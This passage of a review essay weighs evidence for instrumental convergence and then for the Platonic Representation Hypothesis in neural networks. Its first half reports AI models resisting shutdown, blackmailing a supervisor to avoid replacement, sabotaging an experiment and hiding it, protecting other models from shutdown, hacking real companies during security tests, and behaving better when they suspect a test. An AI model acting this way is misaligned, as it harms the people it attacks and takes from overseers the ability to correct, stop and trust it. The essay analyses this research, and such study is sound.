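But these were very simple systems, and Thorstad argues that more capable ones understand instructions well enough to avoid such mistakes. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up the research.

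This answer is good evidence that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but only weak evidence of how it would act. An agent can recognise that its developers would object to something and do it anyway, and some models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's office scenarios. Thorstad is right, though, that a small error in training isn't enough for catastrophe, which would require errors large enough to outweigh everything else the agent has learned to value.

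### An argument without a random draw

Clark avoids counting goals. Suppose an agent with one fixed goal would succeed 90% of the time if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that people will stop it first, in which case it achieves nothing. Its overall chance of success is 81%, and halving the chance of being stopped would raise it to 85.5%. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to fetch coffee, prove a theorem or save the whales.

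This argument doesn't use random goals, so Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to them don't affect it. It does require the agent to choose by expected value and treat its goal as settled. It also requires that the goal not depend on the welfare of the people who can stop the agent, and that the agent not expect their intervention to correct any of its mistakes.

The last assumption is probably the easiest to deny. An agent that suspects it has misunderstood its instructions may do better if people can stop it, since they will tend to do so when it is going wrong. Clark agrees that such an agent can have good reason to defer to people. The argument also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which, for some pairs of outcomes, neither prefer one to the other nor consider them equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building such agents so that they will not resist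 shutdown.

Giving an agent a kind goal doesn't fully solve the problem either. An agent devoted to human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it might still gain by manipulating the people with the authority to stop it. Clark points out that these people may be a tiny share of the population. Even if manipulation harmed them, the loss could be very small compared with the total welfare the agent expects to produce.

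Clark's argument supports the second grade of necessity for the narrow claim that, if the argument's assumptions hold, a lower chance of being stopped is better for the agent's goal, other things being equal. It doesn't follow that the agent will resist being stopped. Clark concedes that without knowing the size of the benefit we have only "an incentive, not a prediction", and that the agent's response depends on how difficult each option is. The agent might try to remove the people who can stop it, influence them or make itself indispensable. It might also find that the easiest way to avoid being switched off is to do the job they asked for.

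## Does similar misbehaviour across AI models confirm instrumental convergence?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models act on the incentive that Clark describes. They put models from competing companies in situations where someone was about to switch them off or replace them. Models from several companies resisted, but each one may not be a separate confirmation of the theory.

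### Tests of shutdown and replacement

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models fetched each problem by running a command, and partway through they learned that the next command would switch them off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered more of the problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

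Palisade also tried telling the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

In one of Anthropic's office scenarios from 2025, a model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models sometimes used blackmail even when they faced only replacement and no conflict over their goals, and explicit warnings didn't reliably stop them.

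Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models from six developers in new scenarios. In one, the model is a research assistant whose team is going ahead with an experiment the model has objected to. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Each of the other eleven models interfered openly in 2 to 13 runs, and only one hid its interference, in a single run.

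The models therefore shared a kind of misbehaviour but differed enormously in how often they engaged in it. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they were searching for failures and refined this scenario mainly against two models, one of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

### What each explanation predicts

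At least five explanations could account for similar misbehaviour in different companies' models, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models reason from a goal to the means | They resist shutdown when it would obstruct their goal, whatever the goal is, and accept it otherwise |
| Models imitate stories about AI | Their behaviour changes with the text about AI in their training data, and they may misbehave with nothing to gain |
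| Training rewards finished tasks | They press on with a task despite evidence of harm, and different rewards change this |
| The instructions are ambiguous | They comply once someone tells them which instruction comes first |
| The tests are alike | The similarity fades when different teams write different tests |

Instrumental convergence is the explanation in the first row. The third row overlaps with it, since rewarding a model for finishing tasks is one way it might acquire a goal.

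### What clearer instructions changed

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team rebuilt Palisade's test to see whether ambiguous instructions had caused the misbehaviour. The team used a stricter standard, under which a model complied only if it requested the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice. Even pausing to look at the files counted as a failure. The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

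| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. When Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, its text also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

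These results are good evidence that the models were not protecting their survival for its own sake, because a model with a survival instinct should have resisted most when it was about to be replaced. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such an instinct. An agent that wants to stay on only to finish its maths has no reason to resist once the maths is done, and neither does an agent that wants to do what the user wants once the user says shutdown takes priority. Ambiguous instructions and instrumental reasoning would therefore produce much the same results.

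One reader of the DeepMind post objected that the models were following exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, and that explicit orders had merely outweighed it. Developers could forbid resistance to shutdown, the reader argued, but they could not list every other harmful shortcut in advance. Another reader distinguished a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model sees that shutdown would stop its present task, from a general kind, in which training has made it preserve itself whatever it is doing, and said the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. The objector answered that there is no separate general kind, since a model only has to notice that the same step helps with more and more tasks.

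The objector is probably right about the theory, which has always been about what helps with a task. But an experiment with one task can't show how far the reasoning would extend to other tasks. Thorstad adds that the test involved no serious harm, and that after a plain instruction to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for blackmail, which no reasonable reading of an office assistant's instructions would permit. But the prompt's wording mattered in tests of this kind too. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming for self-preservation once the prompts stopped stressing how important the model's goal was, and that businesses hardly ever use such language. A model reasoning from goals to means would scheme less without that emphasis, since it has less reason to resist when its goal matters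 less.

### What models have read about AI

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. In some runs, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with before. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts had not stressed any goal.

Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain why a model would save another model, since doing so seldom helps with its own task. In another Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may have learned the behaviour from human writing, in which people protect those they care about.

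*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of training text directly. It compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model answered thousands of questions by choosing between a harmless option and a harmful one. The harmful option served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

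| Training text | Harmful choices | Harmful choices on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column covers new questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Removing most text about AI cut harmful choices by about a third on the main questions and by nearly half on the new ones, so ordinary writing about AI seems to contribute to the problem. The evidence that bad examples make models worse is weaker, because the added documents had a small effect on the main questions and none on the new ones. The 51% may just mean that the model had no strong leaning, since choosing at random would give 50%.

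The four models then received the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. Afterwards, the one that had read the extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Text about AI clearly affects how models behave, but the effect is more complicated than imitation. These were also small models choosing between written options, which is very different from acting in an office or on a network.

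In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the cause of the blackmail in larger models. One possibility was that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Another was that safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, hadn't taught the model how to behave when it could act through tools, so it fell back on what it had learned from web text. They favour the second, partly because reward-based training didn't make the behaviour worse.

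Claude also misbehaved more often in a related scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is hard to explain as pure reasoning from goals to means, because changing the name didn't change the goal or the options. But Claude still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of models behaving well in scenarios much like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%.

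A successful remedy doesn't always reveal the cause. Reading glasses help people see, for example, but a lack of glasses didn't damage their eyesight. Still, if web text is even part of the cause, similar misbehaviour across different companies' models is weaker evidence of instrumental convergence, because the companies train on much of the same text.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during security tests. In these tests, a model is usually told to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The Meta and Anthropic incidents began with configuration errors that left the models connected to the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In one OpenAI case, an agent reached the internet by itself through a previously unknown security flaw.

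Many of the incidents involved the same outside testing company, Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular had misconfigured the test. Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during another Irregular test, and that Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic later described four incidents involving four Claude models and seven runs, all in tests built by one outside partner. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI's models made a similar attack in an Irregular test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models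 hacking during testing* (2026). Like the owls over the builders' doors, such an attack is an odd detail to find twice, but it probably came from the tests rather than the models.

These incidents look more like one experiment repeated on several models than like separate discoveries by four companies. The shared conditions explain why the models were attempting break-ins and how they could reach real targets. They may also explain why so many incidents came to light within a few months. After finding its first three, Anthropic used *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) to urge other developers to search their own records.

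The conditions don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because the Claude models reacted differently to them. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised that it wasn't. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

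Claude Mythos 5 planned to plant a harmful package in a public software library. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. This closely matches what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since the model sought money for a goal that had nothing to do with money. But when it couldn't get any, it found a free email service and went back to the exercise. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned task. The incidents are therefore examples of instrumental reasoning, but not of an open-ended pursuit of power.

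The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in one of its tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs a model acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, which leaves one in the 79 runs of other models. Because the problem was mostly with one model, this test is weak evidence that different companies' models misbehave in the same way.

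### Replaying the British incident

In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project while maintaining that the stranger was a fictional character in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in a simulation. They restarted the model just before the attack and edited its notes to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the test.

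With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. If it had merely misunderstood its situation, the information in the edits should have stopped it. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

An order changed the model's behaviour far more than the facts about harm did, as we would expect from a model trained to finish its task by any route its instructions allow. Its reasoning also fits this explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the owner was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the owner was fictional, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, the model took a file of the kind programmers write for AI assistants as a sign that the owner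 was an AI.

The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let models complete tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic examined its own training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common as reward-based training went on, which counts against the simplest version of the researchers' explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often eight models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

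| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The rates vary as much among Anthropic's own models as across the whole table. If the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 reflects better behaviour, a highly capable model need not attack outsiders. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this far more often, and may have behaved well for that reason.

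Other figures in the table are hard to interpret too. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so restraint may explain little of its 0%. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed someone could be hurt.

In Anthropic's own simulation of the earlier incident with the software library, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, those two newer models attempted an attack in at most 1% of runs. The two studies counted different actions, but the gap shows how much a model's apparent behaviour depends on who wrote the test.

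### Many observations or few?

Similar misbehaviour across companies is evidence against a fault specific to one company, but it amounts to only a few observations in support of instrumental convergence. Models that reason from goals to means would misbehave at many companies, but so would models trained on the same stories, trained with similar rewards or given the same test. Suppose each model would have a 90% chance of resisting shutdown if it reasoned instrumentally, and the same chance if it had the shared training without such reasoning. Seeing ten models resist would then not change the relative odds of the two explanations.

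Counting test designs makes more sense than counting models. There are about five designs: Palisade's maths problems, the office scenarios, the tests of protecting other models, Irregular's exercises and AISI's challenge. Even these are not fully independent, because the models learned from shared web text.

Most of the tests also don't vary the agent's goal, which matters most to the theory. Palisade tested thirteen models but gave them all the same maths problems, and so the same goal. A better test would give the same model different goals, including some that shutdown would serve, such as saving as much electricity as possible. Given one of those goals, a model that reasons from goals to means should accept being switched off, while one that has just picked up a habit of resisting should resist anyway.

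## Do different neural networks really arrive at the same representations?

If a vision network trained on pictures and a language model trained on text both placed dogs close to wolves and far from buses, they would have reached a similar representation from very different data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is happening across the field, and that networks with different data and training objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the world that casts them.

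Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than those that did poorly. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the pictures. However, the similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether this score reflected poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

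According to the hypothesis, networks are more alike than they would be by chance, and they become more alike as they improve. These two claims are easy to confuse.

### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one places close together. They can't compare the networks' internal numbers directly, because one network may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096, and the first number in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

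Suppose two very simple networks represent each input with a single number.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
| Bus | 11 | 21 |
| Rose | 20 | 10 |
| Tulip | 21 | 11 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the main measure in Huh and colleagues' paper, is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in both networks, the car's is the bus and the rose's is the tulip, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1, the highest possible score.

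Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the networks' whole tables of similarities. In our example, we first subtract each network's average, 10.5, from its numbers. We then multiply the results for every pair of inputs. Dog and wolf get a similarity of about 100 in both networks, while dog and tulip get −110 in A and about −5 in B. Finally, we multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and scale the total so that identical tables would score 1. (When each input has many numbers, its similarity to another input is the sum of the products.)

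Our two networks have a CKA of only 0.25, because the flowers are furthest from the animals in A and the vehicles are furthest from them in B. Each item has the same near neighbors in both networks, but the overall layout differs.

### How unrelated networks come to look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. One reason is width, the number of values, d, that a network uses to represent each input. Suppose we fill two representations of n inputs with random numbers. Each column in one will have a slight accidental correlation with each column in the other, and the square of this correlation averages 1/(n − 1). Squares are never negative, so over all d × d pairs of columns they add up to about d²/(n − 1). After CKA's scaling, unrelated networks get a score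 of order d/n by chance.

For purely random numbers, the chance score is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is how many numbers represent each input. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures, so two unrelated random representations would score about 0.5 if each had 1,024 numbers per input and about 0.8 if each had 4,096. Real networks have lower chance scores because many of their numbers rise and fall together. But larger networks are usually wider, so their CKA would tend to rise even if they had nothing in common. Width also inflates the scores of networks that are somewhat alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple model with a fixed number of inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 would appear as nearly 1 if the representations were wide enough.

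Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If one network's ten nearest neighbours of a picture were drawn at random from the other 1,023 pictures, each would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among the other network's ten. For k neighbours and n pictures, the chance score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, however wide the networks are. Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 is about 16 times that.

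Depth also inflates similarity scores. A network processes each input in a series of layers, and every layer has its own representation. Nobody knows beforehand which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one this way gives 768 chances to find a good match.

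Gröger and colleagues show that, for unrelated networks, the best of M scores can exceed the average by on the order of √(log M) times the scores' typical spread. This inflation grows slowly, since √(log M) is 2.2 for the 144 comparisons between two 12-layer networks and 2.6 for 768 comparisons. If the 768 scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

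If the 1,024 inputs vary independently, the chance score for neighbour overlap has a standard deviation of only about 0.001. Picking the best of 768 layer pairs would then raise the chance score from 0.010 to about 0.013. Neither width nor depth can explain a score of 0.16.

### Correcting the scores by shuffling

To find out how high a particular pair of networks would score by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions. This has the same purpose as the null models that biologists use to measure accidental resemblance. The procedure has five steps:

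1. Compare every pair of layers using the correct captions, and keep the best score.
2. Give each picture a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the best score.
3. Repeat the shuffling at least 200 times.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the score 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
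5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the real score is below the threshold, the corrected score is 0.

Shuffling destroys the match between pictures and captions but leaves the networks unchanged, including their width and depth. Searching for the best layers raises the shuffled scores too, so the threshold accounts for this effect.

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.60 with a vision model, and the threshold is 0.50. A larger language model has a CKA of 0.70, and its threshold is 0.63. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.19, so the larger model's apparent advantage disappears. The same correction would lower a neighbour overlap of 0.16, with a threshold of 0.013, only to 0.15.

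Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' 1,024 captioned pictures. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | The whole table of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Positions, after rotating one network to fit the other (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
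| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Who is near whom | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs of networks were still more alike than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. But the evidence that their overall layouts become more alike as language models improve largely disappeared.

Gröger and colleagues also conclude that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They tested this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs and is sensitive to their exact distances. Most pairs of networks showed no significant agreement. However, this test has little room to detect a real match, because at that setting nearly any two networks get an uncorrected score close to 1. At less extreme settings, significant agreement returned, but it no longer grew steadily with the networks' ability.

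They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge only on local neighbourhood relationships. If the Platonic hypothesis is true, this one must be too, but the reverse doesn't follow, as our networks A and B show. Huh and colleagues' main evidence was neighbour overlap, so the correction barely changes their measurement and mostly weakens the much broader conclusion they drew from it.

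### Structure without distances

Neighbour overlap measures only which inputs are nearest to each other, not how far apart they are, while CKA uses the similarities between all the inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues therefore changed two things at once. CKA might have lost its trend because it compares all the inputs or because it depends on distances.

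To separate these explanations, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In network A, the tree runs dog–wolf–car–bus–rose–tulip, and in network B it runs dog–wolf–rose–tulip–car–bus. Each tree has five links, and three appear in both (dog–wolf, car–bus and rose–tulip), so the overlap is 0.6.

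Across the same 204 pairs, tree overlap generally rose with ability even after the correction. You and your colleagues then made both measures stricter by giving a shared link less weight when the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, where a 1% disagreement removed 63% of a link's weight, the neighbour score fell to 5.8% of its original value and the tree score to 5.5%. The drop alone doesn't tell us much, because stricter measures were bound to lower the scores. But the rise with ability also flattened, both locally and globally, which is better evidence that the networks are not converging on distances.

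The evidence for global structure is less convincing. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In our example, all three shared links are nearest-neighbour links, and the networks' trees share no links between groups. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real networks. About 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were nearest-neighbour links, so tree overlap mostly measured the same thing as neighbour overlap. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this remaining overlap grew with model size.

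### Did the correction remove too much?

Shi and colleagues also argue that the shuffling correction may itself have removed the trend in CKA. They calculate CKA's chance score from each layer's effective dimension, which is roughly how many independent directions its representation uses. The chance score is the square root of the product of the two layers' effective dimensions, divided by one less than the number of inputs. Layers with effective dimensions of 100 and 400 would score about 0.2 by chance on 1,024 inputs.

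Different layers therefore have different chance scores, and the correction can compare one layer's real score with another layer's chance score. Suppose layer 1 of a small model matches a vision model with a CKA of 0.40, where chance would give 0.10. Layer 2 doesn't match at all, but its chance score is 0.30. The correction takes the best real score, 0.40, from layer 1 and a threshold of about 0.30 from layer 2, which gives a corrected score of 0.14. In a larger model, layer 1's real score rises to 0.45 and layer 2's chance score rises to 0.40. The corrected score falls to 0.08, even though layer 1's match has improved.

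Shi and colleagues tested the correction on four families of language models. They measured the trend as a rank correlation between CKA and model size, where 1 means CKA always rises with size.

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance score. When Shi and colleagues chose one layer in advance, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

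This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the trend as proof that overall layouts aren't converging, but it isn't good evidence that they are. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results come from only three model sizes each, so even a perfect trend could easily arise by chance. Mixing up layers may not fully explain the loss either. Shi and colleagues expected LLaMA-1 to keep its trend if they corrected each layer pair before choosing the best, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88.

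The two teams also got different results from a version of CKA whose formula already removes the chance score. Shuffling reduced this measure's correlation with ability from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' test, but changed its trend by 0.06 or less in every family in Shi and colleagues' test. Some of the difference may be because Gröger and colleagues pooled models from three families, while Shi and colleagues looked within each family.

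Even neighbour overlap depends on choices that seem minor. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, both trends reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) states that conclusions about convergence between vision and language depend "as much on the measurement setup as on the representations themselves".

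Other recent work suggests that the stronger hypothesis could still be true. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, networks that learn by predicting one view of a scene from another will reach the same representation up to a rotation, even if one learns from pictures and the other from text. The proof requires both kinds of data to show the same states of the world. Full convergence is therefore possible in principle, but ordinary captions don't meet this requirement because they leave out much of what a picture shows.

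### How specific is the likeness?

Shi and colleagues order the possible claims by strength in a lattice. If two networks agree on every distance, they must also agree on which distances are longer than which others. If they agree on that order, they must agree on every input's nearest neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse, and agreement on neighbours and agreement on the tree don't guarantee each other. The Platonic hypothesis belongs at the top of this lattice, while neighbour overlap is near the bottom.

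Vision and language models disagree about which pairs of inputs are further apart, as well as about how far apart they are. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models agree on the order of distances and merely stretch them differently. Allowing any stretching that preserved the order explained almost none of the mismatch left after a simple change of scale and starting point.

The claim that two networks agree on which inputs are near each other is more specific when there are more inputs to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbours may match in both networks just because there are few other vehicles. In a collection of a million, both networks may find sensible neighbours that don't match, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the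 same make of car for the language model.

Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. With k fixed at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test measured agreement on broad categories.

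Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer comparison, since an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. This is true, but a finer comparison doesn't have to lower the score. When they enlarged a collection from 256 pictures to 16,384, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed. The fall therefore reflects a real difference in how vision and language models arrange similar things.

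Researchers also disagree about whether the coarse likeness is still growing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that poor captions partly explain this. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 across 21 language models. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, both before and after the shuffling correction. It was still 0.59 when the researchers cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' clarity seems to matter more than their length. However, scores on a maths test did not correlate significantly with overlap.

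With good captions, overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3, higher than the overlap between the picture and text halves of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. But two vision models or two language models reach about 0.5. These comparisons used 1,024 items, so they too mostly reflect broad categories.

None of these measures can establish what the networks represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light produces the same internal state as a dog, we need some reason to say that the state means "dog" and not "dog, or horse in poor light". This question would remain open even if two networks had identical tables of similarities. Landau and Keren argue that similar structure is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained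 on large datasets develop similar useful ways of organising the data.

Vision and language models resemble each other only loosely, so their likeness is poor evidence that any particular representation is necessary. Networks could arrange their inputs in countless ways and still put dogs nearer to wolves than to buses. Networks of the same kind agree in much finer detail. In Koepke and colleagues' largest collections, the overlap between pairs of such networks stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. But one of those pairs was a smaller and a larger version of the same language model, which is hardly a case of independent convergence.

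## Is the agreement between networks due to the world, the data or the architecture?

Two networks may be alike because there are few ways to describe the world well. They may also be alike because they learned from the same data or have the same architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections that developers choose before training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers vary some of these factors and keep the others the same.

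| Comparison | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Most of the architecture | Random starting numbers |
| Image generators trained on separate photographs | The collection the photographs come from | The photographs, and sometimes the architecture |
| Text models from different developers | The kind of data and the aim of training | The training texts, and sometimes the architecture |
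| Repeated analyses of one network | The network and the data | The random start of each analysis |
| Networks and human brains | The scenes they respond to | Nearly everything else |

### Networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a network's internal numbers are random. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 14 trained language models and untrained versions of them on 800 questions. The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones, with an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 against 0.612.

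Two questions that share most of their words enter a network as similar numbers, and an untrained network, whose weights are random, will usually keep them fairly similar. Any two untrained networks will therefore tend to place similarly worded questions close together. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes networks less alike than they were at the start, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared patterns in language.

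Width may have inflated the untrained networks' CKA, but their neighbour overlap was higher too.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) made the same comparison for one pair of models, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's FLAN-T5, and got a different result for neighbour overlap.

| Measure | Usama and Chang, untrained | Usama and Chang, trained | Cárdenas Piepereit, untrained | Cárdenas Piepereit, trained |
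|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained pair's very low CKA to a few internal numbers that grow large enough to dominate the measure. Neighbour overlap is less sensitive to such numbers, and training increased it by a factor of three to six.

The two studies may not conflict. Usama and Chang's models all read text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 that Cárdenas Piepereit examined reads in both directions. Perhaps untrained networks resemble each other only if their architectures do, and training makes networks with similar architectures less alike and those with different architectures more alike. This is a guess based on only one pair of models with different architectures.

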